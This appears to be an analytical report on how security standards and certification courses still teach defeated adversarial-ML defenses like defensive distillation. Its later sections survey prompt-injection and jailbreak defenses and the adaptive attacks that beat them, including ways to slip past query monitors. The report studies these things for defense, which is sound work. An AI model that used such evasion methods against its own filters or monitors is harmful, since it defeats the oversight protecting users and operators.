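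A more accurate warning appears under a different control, which hides the model's confidence scores from users. OWASP notes that this control can resemble gradient masking, "a fragile defense if used alone". Hiding the scores makes it harder for a black-box attacker to estimate a gradient, but Vassilev and colleagues describe several attacks that need only the final label. One of the earliest, the Boundary Attack, starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong. The attacker therefore needs more queries when the scores are hidden, but can still carry out the attack. OWASP could fix most of the problem with the entry that lists masking as a defense by moving this warning there.

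### Defensive distillation

Vassilev and colleagues' section on these defenses does not mention defensive distillation. A specialist would know that the paragraph on masking applies to it, but a student who met the term in a course and looked it up there might not. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro leave out both defenses and cover adversarial training, the rejection of unusual inputs, and models with certified robustness. This is reasonable for a short guide and keeps failed techniques out of courses based on it, but it can't correct a reader who already believes those techniques work.

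ETSI accurately describes the method, which it calls a "distillation network", but then says it is "less effective against adaptive attackers". This understates the result of the paper it cites, in which Carlini and Wagner broke the defense completely. It also misleadingly suggests that only adaptive attackers get through. Carlini and Wagner's attacks were general-purpose, so someone using them today would not need to know that the target had been distilled.

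OWASP's entry on "adversarial robust distillation" describes a student model that copies a teacher's softened outputs, and it cites the original paper on defensive distillation. The entry's name is easily confused with adversarially robust distillation, a different method. In that method, the teacher has usually already been through adversarial training, a defense that works, and the student learns to give the teacher's answers even on altered inputs. The OWASP entry says that its version increases resilience by smoothing the model's decision boundaries, then advises care because "security concerns have arisen". *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, the second and last of the entry's research references, states the problem more clearly in its title than the entry does.

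MITRE's wording has become worse over time. In late 2024, MITRE still called ATLAS entry AML.M0003 "Model Hardening" and advised readers to make models robust with techniques "such as adversarial training or network distillation". "Network distillation" could have meant the ordinary technique for shrinking models, which isn't a defense, or defensive distillation, or the robust kind just described, and a generous reader could assume the last.

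On 31 July 2026, MITRE rewrote the entry and renamed it "Predictive AI Model Hardening". Predictive AI here means models that classify or forecast rather than generate text or images. The new text lists adversarial training, robust model architectures, defensive distillation and certified robustness methods. Presumably the editors had always meant defensive distillation and wanted to make that clear. MITRE now recommends the technique by name, ten years after Carlini and Wagner broke it.

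In MITRE's defense, the entry says only that robustness techniques "may include" these four, so an engineer could follow it by using adversarial training alone. The rewrite also added certified robustness, which is an improvement. But the entry doesn't help an engineer choose among the four. It has no caveats or references, although MITRE provides four references for its guardrails entry and five for its entry on red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it).

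### Clean-up steps and detectors

The same documents also list defenses that clean up an input before the model sees it, and detectors that try to reject adversarial examples. Some of these entries are less accurate than the ones on distillation.

Athalye and colleagues defeated input transformations including total variance minimization, which smooths a picture while keeping its main edges, and image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones. In its entry on these methods, ETSI reports that their designers showed both "are effective" and does not mention the later attack. ETSI does warn in its overview that adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken most defenses of this general kind, and it cites Athalye and colleagues' paper. A reader would have to follow that citation to learn that the broken defenses included image quilting.

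OWASP says input distortion, which means adding noise to an input, smoothing it or compressing it, is "effective against both evasion attacks and data poisoning attacks", the latter being attacks that tamper with a model's training data. It acknowledges that attackers can find ways around the defense, and correctly points out that shattered gradients don't affect attacks that use no gradients. It also says that Random Transformations, a method that applies randomly chosen changes with random settings, makes attacks computationally difficult. A similar argument was made for random resizing and padding, and it proved wrong. OWASP's references include the papers on both defenses and the paper that showed how to break random resizing and padding.

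MITRE handled this better in its July 2026 revision. In the old entry on input restoration, it only advised readers to preprocess all inputs "to nullify or reverse potential adversarial perturbations". In the new one, it advises them to test any such method against "adaptive adversaries that account for the preprocessing operation", which reflects the main lesson of the research. Yet on the same day MITRE rewrote the entries on model hardening and on detecting adversarial inputs without adding that advice to either. For detection, it suggests statistical tests and auxiliary models, although Carlini and Wagner had defeated detectors of both types in 2017.

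OWASP's text on detectors is more cautious than its reading list. OWASP warns that an attacker could fool the detector and the main model together, and that detection needs regular re-evaluation. Its references include four of the seven papers whose detectors Carlini and Wagner attacked, but not Carlini and Wagner's paper on those attacks. They do include a 2022 paper in which Tramèr proved that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly, because one could in principle use a reliable detector to build a robust, though very slow, classifier. Vassilev and colleagues conclude from this that detection is as challenging as designing a defense.

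### What the documents recommend instead

All five documents list adversarial training, and all except OWASP's chapter prominently feature methods that provide a mathematical guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues call three classes of defense resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification.

Formal verification tries to prove that a particular network is robust. The engineer specifies an input and a permitted amount of change, and a program tries to determine whether any change within that limit alters the network's answer. Reluplex, an early tool, turns the network and the question into logical and arithmetic constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them all. Any input it finds is an adversarial example, and if it shows that none exists, the network is robust around the original input. The search becomes extremely slow as networks grow, so Reluplex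 works only on small ones.

AI², another tool that Vassilev and colleagues describe, uses approximation to handle larger networks. It follows a whole region of inputs through the network and, at each layer, computes a simple shape that is certain to contain every result. If the final shape lies entirely within one answer, the network is proven to give that answer for every input in the region. If it does not, the network might still be robust, because the shapes include some results that no real input would produce. ETSI also distinguishes between exact and approximate methods. Vassilev and colleagues list the main obstacles as poor scaling, the amount of computation required and restrictions on the operations a network may contain. They regard resisting attacks without losing accuracy as an open problem.

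The documents openly describe the weaknesses of adversarial training. ETSI warns that its protection is insufficient for some applications and that it lengthens training. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro note that it carries no theoretical guarantee. OWASP lists four drawbacks: it adds a lot of training time, scales badly to large models, can lead to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) and may not work against new attacks. But OWASP's entry on distillation has only one vague sentence of warning, so an engineer comparing the two defenses could reasonably conclude that distillation is less demanding and has fewer known problems.

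### Revisions and citations

Revision does not reliably fix these entries. In July 2024, ETSI reissued its 2021 survey as technical report TR 104 222, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024). Cadzow (2025), in *Polish presidency AI workshop*, lists it among the ETSI committee's publications. The editors made small changes to the wording, such as adding an abbreviation and a sentence explaining that mitigations can prevent, detect or respond to attacks. The 96 numbered references are the same as in 2021.

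The reissue therefore cites no research from the three years between the two editions. Its summary table still lists model hardening as an approach to adversarial examples. It still refers to an early draft for NIST's view, although NIST had published a full report in January 2024. According to the notice at the front, the document is intended for professionals with enough experience to interpret it, and comes with no warranty that it is "technically accurate or sufficient". A specialist could work out what "less effective" means by reading the cited papers, but would have little need of the survey.

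The documents often cite one another, but usually not on whether a defense works. Vassilev and colleagues refer to ATLAS as a collection of demonstrated attacks, including ones on malware detectors and an email filter. MITRE's entry on red-teaming, in the same 2026 release that recommends defensive distillation, cites a NIST document on generative AI and an OWASP guide. OWASP sends readers to ATLAS for a description of the attack. ETSI (2021) announced its survey as a response to threats identified by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and in an earlier ETSI report. An editor following these citations could easily have reached NIST's account of the failures, but would have found nothing in them that prompted a search for it.

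OWASP's catalogue matches its entries to controls from ENISA's guidance, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021). The control titles that OWASP quotes are general, such as "Apply modifications on inputs" and "Choose and define a more resilient model design". A control worded this way does not go out of date when researchers break a technique, but it leaves the choice of technique to someone else. OWASP matches "a more resilient model design" to its distillation entry. A company that relied on this match could adopt a defeated defense and record that it had followed the advice of an EU agency.

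International standards do little to counter this. ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 overview of trustworthiness in AI, has a section on the threat of adversarial attacks. But in November 2026 OWASP still marked its entries on detection, adversarial training, input distortion and distillation as "not covered yet in ISO/IEC standards". OWASP also notes that ISO/IEC TR 24029, which deals with the robustness of neural networks, does not explicitly discuss adversarial inputs. By OWASP's account, a company that consults only ISO/IEC standards will find no advice for or against defensive distillation.

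## What do certification courses and exams teach?

Only one of the security credentials compared here has official course material that names gradient masking or defensive distillation, and it gives each a lesson. Two commercial training companies recommend distillation without a caveat. The larger certification bodies name neither defense in their public outlines, but one directs candidates to MITRE ATLAS, where MITRE recommends distillation.

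A certification body is responsible for its own outline and course, but not for the study guides that other companies sell to its candidates. Outlines have only a few words on each topic, and the bodies keep their exam questions secret, so the exam or course may still cover a defense that the outline leaves out.

### The two lessons in AI+ Security Level 3

*AI+ Security Level 3* is a five-day course with an exam from AI CERTs, a company that offers about 50 certifications in AI and blockchain. The course's lesson list includes lessons 4.5, "Gradient Masking and Input Transformations", and 4.6, "Defensive Distillation for Hardening AI Models".

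A lesson's title doesn't show whether the lesson mentions the defeats. An instructor could begin lesson 4.6 by explaining that Carlini and Wagner broke the method in 2016, though the title suggests otherwise. AI CERTs' *AI+ Security Level 3 Program Detailed Curriculum* (2024) also describes each lesson in a sentence. The distillation lesson examines the method as a way to strengthen models, "focusing on its effectiveness in increasing resilience", and the masking lesson covers techniques "aimed at preventing adversarial attacks on AI models". Neither description mentions a successful attack.

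That silence is only moderate evidence. The company may describe every defense favourably, since its description of adversarial training has no caveat either, although that defense has well-known drawbacks. But elsewhere in the curriculum it promises to cover weaknesses, including the disadvantages of two kinds of intrusion detection and the limits of traditional AI models. An accurate lesson on distillation's effectiveness would have to teach that it barely works. The lessons probably present both defenses as sound, but only someone who has taken the course could confirm this.

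Of these four lessons, only lesson 4.4, on adversarial training, covers a defense that Vassilev and colleagues call resilient. Lesson 4.7 covers ensembles, and the module has no lesson on randomised smoothing or formal verification. Lesson 4.5 covers input transformations as well as masking, and Athalye and colleagues defeated both.

AI CERTs' *Certified AI+ Security Level 3 (AIC-SEC-301) Exam Blueprint* (2024) names neither defense. It lists "Defense Mechanisms Against Adversarial Attacks" as one of four topics in a module that accounts for five of the exam's 50 questions. The pass mark is 35, so a candidate could get all five wrong and still pass. Any harm is therefore more likely to come from the lessons than from the exam.

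Holders must recertify every year, which gives AI CERTs a regular chance to tell them about corrections. The company has also added a module on AI agents to the online course, beyond the twelve in the 2024 blueprint. The list still includes both lessons on defeated defenses.

### Is the credential accredited?

AI CERTs has described its accreditation status in three different ways. In a blog post about ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people, it says it is accredited but doesn't name an accreditation body. On an undated web page titled *ANSI National Accreditation Board*, it says it is "actively pursuing" accreditation from ANAB, the US accreditation body. In a press release about a training partner, it describes its programs as "aligned with" the standard. That is a weaker claim than being accredited, because a company can align its exams with a standard without any outside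 audit.

These statements may date from different times, so they don't necessarily conflict. But AI CERTs doesn't claim accreditation on the sales page for AI+ Security Level 3 or in the exam blueprint, and accreditation for one exam would not necessarily extend to another. An employer who needs an accredited credential should ask for a certificate that names both this exam and the body that accredited it.

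In the blog post, AI CERTs tells readers that accreditation lets them be confident the content is "current and industry-relevant". The auditors check whether an exam reflects the job but not whether the techniques in it work, so accreditation would not make lesson 4.6 any more reliable.

### Courses from outside companies

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, offers a credential called Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). A separate company, RooCloud, offers a video lesson with written questions and answers, *Controls for AI Threats*, for people preparing for that exam. RooCloud says that a distilled model is "far more resilient and harder to fool with deceptive inputs", but does not mention that anyone has broken this defense.

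RooCloud also gets the method wrong. It describes a large teacher and a smaller student, which is the ordinary technique for shrinking models. It credits the teacher's "pure, confident answers" for the improvement, but defensive distillation makes those answers less confident. In its next answer, RooCloud says regularization (training techniques that discourage a model from memorising its examples) makes it "nearly impossible" for attackers to map a model's decision boundaries by probing. The substitute-network attacks needed so few queries that this is a very strong claim to make for a routine part of training.

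The mistake could matter because RooCloud presents the lesson as a guide to evaluating security claims "from any vendor". An auditor who believed the lesson might accept defensive distillation as evidence that a vendor's model is robust. But RooCloud also recommends adversarial testing in the same lesson, in which a company attacks its own system, and a competent test would expose the defense's weakness.

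None of this comes from ISACA's own outline, *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, which names no defenses. The nearest topic is "threats and vulnerabilities specific to AI", in a domain that makes up 46% of the exam. ISACA also expects candidates to evaluate "the design and effectiveness of controls specific to AI", and an auditor who did this properly would find that distillation fails.

ISACA also publishes an official AAIA Review Manual. RooCloud cites only its own lesson, not the manual, so the words "far more resilient" are RooCloud's. The manual may well discuss distillation, since RooCloud covers it and exam-preparation companies have a commercial reason to follow the exam closely. But that is weak evidence about the manual's contents, and it gives no evidence that ISACA thinks the defense works.

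ISACA's credential for security managers, Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM), is similar in this respect. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* lists three domains and 22 tasks without naming a defense. Two of the tasks are to review AI security controls regularly and to watch for outside developments that call for a new risk assessment. A published attack on a defense the company uses is such a development.

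The other outside course, uCertify's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, leads to a certificate of completion, not a professional credential. uCertify advertises the course's topics as "mapped to the official exam objectives" but doesn't name the exam. The course lists defensive distillation among its "robust defenses", along with adversarial training and differential privacy, a technique that mainly limits what a model reveals about the people in its training data. One of its 36 practical exercises is called "Strengthening Models Using Feature Squeezing and Defensive Distillation".

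An exercise like this could mislead students more than a lecture would. The course teaches the fast gradient sign method, which fails when applied directly to a distilled network. Students who tested their distilled network with it would see the attack fail and conclude from their own experiment that the defense works. If the exercise also had them run Carlini and Wagner's modified attack, they would see that the defense can be broken.

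### How SecAI+ takes in a defense by reference

A syllabus can lead students to a defeated defense without naming it. SecAI+ is an AI security credential from CompTIA, which has awarded more than four million IT certifications. It launched on 17 February 2026, according to CompTIA's *SecAI+*, and ANAB has since accredited it under ISO/IEC 17024. CompTIA's (2025) exam objectives mention neither gradient masking nor defensive distillation.

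Objective 2.1 requires candidates to use "AI threat-modeling resources" and names ATLAS as one. Objective 2.6 lists attacks and eight "compensating controls" to use against them. The attacks include "input manipulation", a term broad enough to cover adversarial examples. Most of the controls are general security measures, such as encryption and access controls, or filters and templates for language models. Rate limits can slow an attacker who needs many queries, but none of the eight controls makes a model more robust. An instructor who wants to explain how to protect a malware classifier has to look elsewhere, and ATLAS is an obvious place to start.

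MITRE did not recommend defensive distillation by name in ATLAS until the end of July 2026, five months after the SecAI+ exam launched. An instructor who consulted ATLAS in August while preparing a SecAI+ lesson could therefore have added the defense in good faith, even though CompTIA had not changed its exam objectives.

Distillation could also appear on the exam, though there is no sign that CompTIA has written a question about it. CompTIA warns candidates that the exam may include related technologies missing from its lists of examples, and it can write new questions under the existing objectives.

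Objective 2.1 can fairly be read as asking candidates to use ATLAS only for threat modeling, which means working out what attackers might do and doesn't require adopting any of its countermeasures. That reading makes CompTIA less responsible if candidates learn failed defenses from ATLAS. They can still learn them there, because ATLAS presents attacks and countermeasures together and the objectives include no warning about the countermeasures.

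Referring to an outside catalogue also lets instructors pick up corrections without CompTIA revising anything. If MITRE removed distillation from the entry, every instructor who checked ATLAS afterwards would see the change, though slides already written would still contain the old advice. CompTIA expects to retire this version of the exam in early 2029, about three years after launch, which leaves time for both errors and corrections in ATLAS to spread through courses.

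The objectives also name two OWASP lists, the LLM Top 10 and the Machine Learning Security Top 10. CompTIA does not refer candidates to the OWASP AI Exchange, a separate resource whose entries on masking and distillation carry weak caveats. EXIN, a Dutch exam institute, hosts a copy of the AI Exchange, so its candidates can find those entries more easily, but its exams do not necessarily cover them.

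CompTIA could fix the problem with little effort. Objective 4.3 already names a NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework, which is a general guide to managing AI risk. If CompTIA added the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues to objective 2.1, candidates would have an account of the failures next to the catalogue that omits them.

### Outlines that name neither defense

GIAC, the certification arm of the SANS Institute, a large security training company, offers several AI credentials. Its machine-learning exam, GMLE, covers statistics, Python, neural networks and anomaly detection. GIAC lists neither defense among the objectives, but it doesn't list adversarial examples either. Security analysts could therefore earn the credential by learning to build detectors, without finding out that attackers can fool those detectors. They wouldn't be misled about distillation, but they would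 have no reason to look for a defense that works.

GIAC's newer exams are mostly about language models and other generative AI. GIAC says its AI Platform Security credential, on general sale since July 2026, covers the security of generative AI applications and the systems used to develop them. The AI Penetration Tester exam, which goes on general sale in February 2027, tests candidates on attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The Offensive AI Analyst exam requires candidates to use AI for tasks such as phishing simulations and finding software flaws. Neither gradient masking nor defensive distillation appears in the three exam outlines, though an instructor could still mention either defense in the SANS courses tied to GIAC's AI certifications.

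EC-Council, another large certification body, offers the Certified Offensive AI Security Professional credential (COASP). In *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional* (2026), it promises that holders can "build defenses that survive real-world attacks". *COASP Brochure v3* (2026), from EC-Council's university, ECCU, lists ten modules, including "Adversarial Machine Learning and Model Privacy Attacks" and "AI Security Testing, Evaluation, and Hardening". No module title mentions either defense. A module on hardening could recommend distillation, report its defeat or ignore it, so COASP's module titles are no better evidence than those of AI CERTs.

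ISC2, which runs some of the best-known general security certifications, has yet to decide most of what it will teach about AI security. Guidance from ISC2 (2026) maps AI concepts to the topics of its existing exams. For the entry-level exam, it covers AI mainly as a tool for defenders, for example in firewalls and in systems that spot unusual logins. In *Cybersecurity professionals are invited to help establish a global standard* (2026), ISC2 asks practitioners to help define the content of a dedicated AI security certification it is developing, and says it expects a pilot exam by the end of the year. Before the first exam outline is final, practitioners who know the research could point out which defenses have been shown to fail.

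The table separates what certification bodies publish themselves from what outside companies teach.

| Material | Kind | Gradient masking | Defensive distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ Security Level 3 curriculum, AI CERTs | Official course | Has a lesson; description has no caveat | Has a lesson; description stresses effectiveness |
| AI+ Security Level 3 blueprint, AI CERTs | Official outline | Not named | Not named |
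| SecAI+, CompTIA | Official outline | Not named | Not named, but refers to ATLAS |
| AAIA, ISACA | Official outline | Not named | Not named |
| AAISM, ISACA | Official outline | Not named | Not named |
| Four AI and machine-learning exams, GIAC | Official outlines | Not named | Not named |
| COASP, ECCU | Official module titles | Not named | Not named |
| AAIA preparation, RooCloud | Outside company | Not named | Recommended without caveat |
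| *Adversarial Machine Learning*, uCertify | Outside company | Not named | Recommended without caveat |

These rows are not a random sample. They include well-known certification bodies, but also courses that attract attention because they mention one of the defenses, so the proportion of rows that recommend distillation is not an estimate for the whole market. The "not named" entries are also weak evidence. Judged by the AI CERTs blueprint alone, AI+ Security Level 3 would look as free of defeated defenses as SecAI+, but the course has a lesson on each of them. A reliable count would require the full lesson texts and exam questions of a representative set of credentials.

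The table is evidence that some people are paying for courses that present defensive distillation as a working defense years after researchers defeated it, but not that certification bodies in general teach this.

### The same defenses in a university lecture

A course can cover a failed defense and still be accurate. Vakanski's (2024) lecture *Defenses against Evasion Attacks*, for a University of Idaho course on adversarial machine learning, covers gradient masking and defensive distillation at length. When introducing masking, Vakanski notes that it can confuse attackers but "cannot eliminate the existence of adversarial examples". After covering the main masking techniques, Vakanski describes Athalye and colleagues' attacks and their conclusion that most such defenses give a false sense of security.

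The lecture also classifies defensive distillation as a form of gradient masking, so students can see that the general limitation applies to it. Vakanski gives Papernot and colleagues' original results on the first slide about distillation and notes there that Carlini and Wagner's later attacks got past the defense. The lecture then covers adversarial training, the accuracy lost by using it, and certified defenses, so students also learn what to use instead.

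The slides are an imperfect example. Only one line in the fourteen slides on distillation mentions that the method failed, and several slides repeat the original favourable findings, such as the claim that robustness rises with temperature, which Carlini and Wagner later contradicted. One slide shows the cause of the failure, with logits of 3, −3 and 1 growing to 300, −300 and 100 when the temperature returns to 1, but it doesn't explain that an attacker can divide them by 100 again. The slides on feature squeezing, a detector that simplifies a picture and checks whether the model's answer changes, mention no successful attack, although He and colleagues had broken it in 2017.

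One lecture can't show that universities teach the subject better than certification courses do. The comparison is also uneven because Vakanski had a whole course for adversarial machine learning, while AI CERTs gives it one module in twelve, alongside topics such as blockchain and building security. But the warning about distillation takes up only one bullet point on a slide, which would fit easily into lesson 4.6.

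## Do the defenses now taught for language models fail in the same way?

Most of the currently taught defenses that researchers have tested fail against an adaptive attacker, although not because they hide gradients. Newer security exams concentrate on language models, so candidates are now more likely to study prompt firewalls than defensive distillation. CompTIA's SecAI+ objectives list controls against two attacks in particular, jailbreaking and prompt injection. In jailbreaking, a user tries to make the model produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for building a weapon. In the most worrying form of prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a document, email or web page, and an innocent user's model reads and follows them.

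Both attacks exploit the way language models take in text. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) explains that the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved document reach the model as one sequence of text. The model cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on.

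### Filters, templates and limits on damage

A prompt firewall scans text before it reaches the model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It is often a small classifier trained on harmless text and known attacks. "Guardrail" is a broader term for a filter or rule applied to the model's input, or to its output before anyone sees it.

A prompt template is fixed wording that the developer puts around text from outside sources. It might mark a document as data, or repeat the user's request after the document. A template works only if the model follows it.

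Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. If an email assistant can read messages but not send them, a planted instruction can't make it forward a confidential one. The model may still try to follow the instruction, but it can do less harm. Least privilege is much less useful against jailbreaking, where the harm is usually in the text the model writes.

Access controls, also on CompTIA's list, limit damage in a similar way. CompTIA lists "circumventing AI guardrails" as an attack, so it doesn't present guardrails as unbeatable, but the objectives contain no indication of how often attackers succeed.

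### Twelve defenses and a persistent attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve defenses of four kinds: prompt templates, filters, extra model training, and tests meant to be hidden from the attacker. For most of these defenses, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested with fixed lists of old attacks or with general-purpose automated attacks not adjusted to the defense.

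Nasr and colleagues instead used a loop in which the attacker proposes a piece of text, sees how the defended system responds, scores the result, and revises the most promising attempts. In one version, a language model rewrote the text and could make up to 800 queries for each scenario. In another, the team trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for attempts that came closer to success. They also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat some of the same defenses.

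The table gives results for seven defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant uses tools such as email and a calendar while reading text that an attacker has planted. The static attack uses AgentDojo's stock wording. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the assistant completed.

| Defense | How it works | Static attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
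|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Template that marks off outside text | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Template that repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
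| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks on the two templates succeeded as little as 1% of the time and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that its designers had already trained to resist injection, and on which the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time without the template. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, Spotlighting made almost no difference even to the static attack. Adaptive attacks did not reach 95% on every model, since Spotlighting held them to 47% on GPT-5 Mini.

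On Gemini-2.5 Pro, attackers did about as well against Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and PromptGuard as against the bare model, so these three count as defeated in this report. Attacks only weakened PIGuard, but PIGuard also nearly halved the number of tasks the assistant completed. A filter that blocks a lot of harmless text will also block some attacks, and Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its remaining protection if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

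The remaining five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an automatically optimized safety prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method aimed at jailbreaks. It also worked in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret phrase to repeat and treats failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. Its designers had reported almost no missed attacks, but the attackers got past it every time and redirected the model to their own task about as well as if it had no defense.

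On the 29 scenarios that both human competitors and the automated search attempted, at least one competitor succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the competitors, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Still, a defense that survives an automated test may fail against human attackers.

Some of this closely resembles what happened with image classifiers. Attackers fooled the filter and the model with the same text, just as Carlini and Wagner had fooled detectors and classifiers with the same picture. The training defenses failed as adversarial training does when engineers use a weak attack, because the model learned to resist only the attacks it had seen. But none of these defenses depended on spoiling a gradient, and gradients were not much use to the attackers, since changing one word can alter a model's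 behaviour unpredictably. The common fault was that the designers tested their defenses against old attacks and assumed the results would hold for new ones.

### What has held up in 2026

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defenses against a much weaker attacker. The attacker didn't know which defense was in place, saw only whether its planted text worked, and had six rounds to rewrite the text with a language model. The rewriting raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini-2.5-Flash, a more resistant model, the success rate against PIGuard was only 4.6% after rewriting.

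The filters did worst when the user relied on outside text to specify the task. Ma and colleagues distinguish fully specified requests, such as changing an address to one given in the request, from open-ended ones, such as "do all the tasks on my to-do list". On GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard, the attack succeeded on 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. An item planted on a to-do list doesn't have to look like an attack, because the user has asked the assistant to do everything on the list. This weakness matters in practice because people use assistants largely to avoid spelling out every step.

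Defenses that limit what the assistant can do held up much better. Progent limits the assistant to the tools the user's request calls for. ROPE allows a sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, only if it can be traced to the user. CaMeL plans actions before reading any outside text and tracks where each piece of information came from. None of the three has to recognise an attack. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52.4% with no defense. Ma and colleagues call CaMeL the most effective defense overall.

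These limits reduce the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completes. The drop was at most 7 percentage points for Progent and ROPE, but CaMeL had the largest drop of any defense on four of the five models. If a user asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, it has to take the payee from the file, and a strict rule about where information comes from could block a legitimate payment.

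The results are also provisional. Four of *AutoDojo*'s authors helped design ROPE, and its attacker had few attempts and no knowledge of the defenses. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defenses because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That counts in CaMeL's favour, but the study did not test it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes attacking Progent and CaMeL with full knowledge of their rules, and says the outcome of a strong attack of this kind is not yet known.

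The results from November 2026 are worse for defenders. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, studied assistants that browse the web by looking at pages and clicking. They added ordinary-looking pop-ups to copies of ten real websites. The buttons on the pop-ups led to a download, a false sign-in page or a request for permissions. The attacker knew how each defense worked, but not its internal settings, and had up to ten rounds to adjust the pop-up.

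Attacks succeeded on average 91.87% of the time across ten defense configurations for assistants that see only the screen, and 91.99% across eleven for assistants that also read the page's code. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant completed the harmful action before any alarm. Even the best of the eleven configurations must have let through at least about 12% of attacks, because the average would otherwise be lower even if the other ten had stopped none.

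These defenses included filters, added warnings, and guards that check whether each proposed click fits the user's task. These guards act on the assistant's actions, as Progent does, but they rely on a model's judgment of what it can see, and a misleading button can fool that model too. So a control on actions isn't necessarily a strict limit. Another benchmark from the same month, *MetaPI* (2026), concludes that no existing defense is both highly secure and highly useful under adaptive attack.

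One detector did well in its designers' own adaptive test, in which the attacker knew how it worked. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that follows a prompt through the model's successive layers and checks whether it stays close to harmless prompts throughout. Jailbreaks tend to start near harmful requests and move towards harmless ones later. The detector caught 85% of jailbreaks in the adaptive test, while an older detector that looks at particular layers caught almost none. This is promising, but almost all of the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented had also come with their designers' own adaptive tests. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, which a company renting a model usually lacks.

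### Is a beaten defense still worth having?

ETSI argues that breakable defenses are worth listing because they may be good enough where adaptive attacks are unlikely. This argument is stronger for language models than it was for gradient masking, because a prompt filter stops some of the copied and careless attacks that a public chatbot receives. Nasr and colleagues themselves call filters "useful—but limited".

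Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers give attackers unlimited access to the model and then reject any defense that isn't almost perfect. In a real company, the model is one part of a larger system, and an attacker who has to send it many queries can be noticed. One of their examples is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records, in which the attacker is a nurse or doctor with full access to the detection model. They point out that anyone with that access would already be a serious security problem of a more ordinary kind.

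Eykholt and colleagues also tested how easily attacks can be detected. Against an image classifier with no monitoring, their white-box and black-box attacks both succeeded in all 100 trials. They then added a monitor that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if any was too similar. On an adversarially trained classifier, the monitor caught the white-box attack 93 times out of 100 and the black-box attack 87 times. An attacker could evade it by sending enough harmless pictures between attempts, but this took extra queries and a good guess at how many past queries the monitor checked. They conclude that even a detector that attackers can evade slows them down and gives the defender time to respond.

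Their evidence about real attackers includes the phishing study mentioned earlier, by Apruzzese and colleagues, in which the phishers relied on simple tricks such as blurring and misspelling, and none used a published attack algorithm. This supports the claim that researchers worry about the wrong attackers. It is weaker support for keeping a filter that has only passed static tests, because attackers who blur a logo until the page gets through are adapting to the filter, and they need no mathematics to do it.

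The main reply is that repeating an attack now takes few resources. The attacker in *AutoDojo* needed only access to a commercial language model and somewhere to post text that the assistant would read. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini-2.5 Pro, attacks first succeeded after a median of 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defense. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attacks with a small, freely available model on a single consumer graphics card, taking about four minutes per target.

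Bayoumi and colleagues also measured how much of the attacker's gain came from learning. They gave the attacker ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded with one fixed prompt and with ten adaptive attempts. The self-reminder is a template that restates the model's safety obligations after the user's message. The layered defense combines the self-reminder with Spotlighting and has the model review its answer for harm before releasing it.

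| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed | Llama-3.1-8B, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
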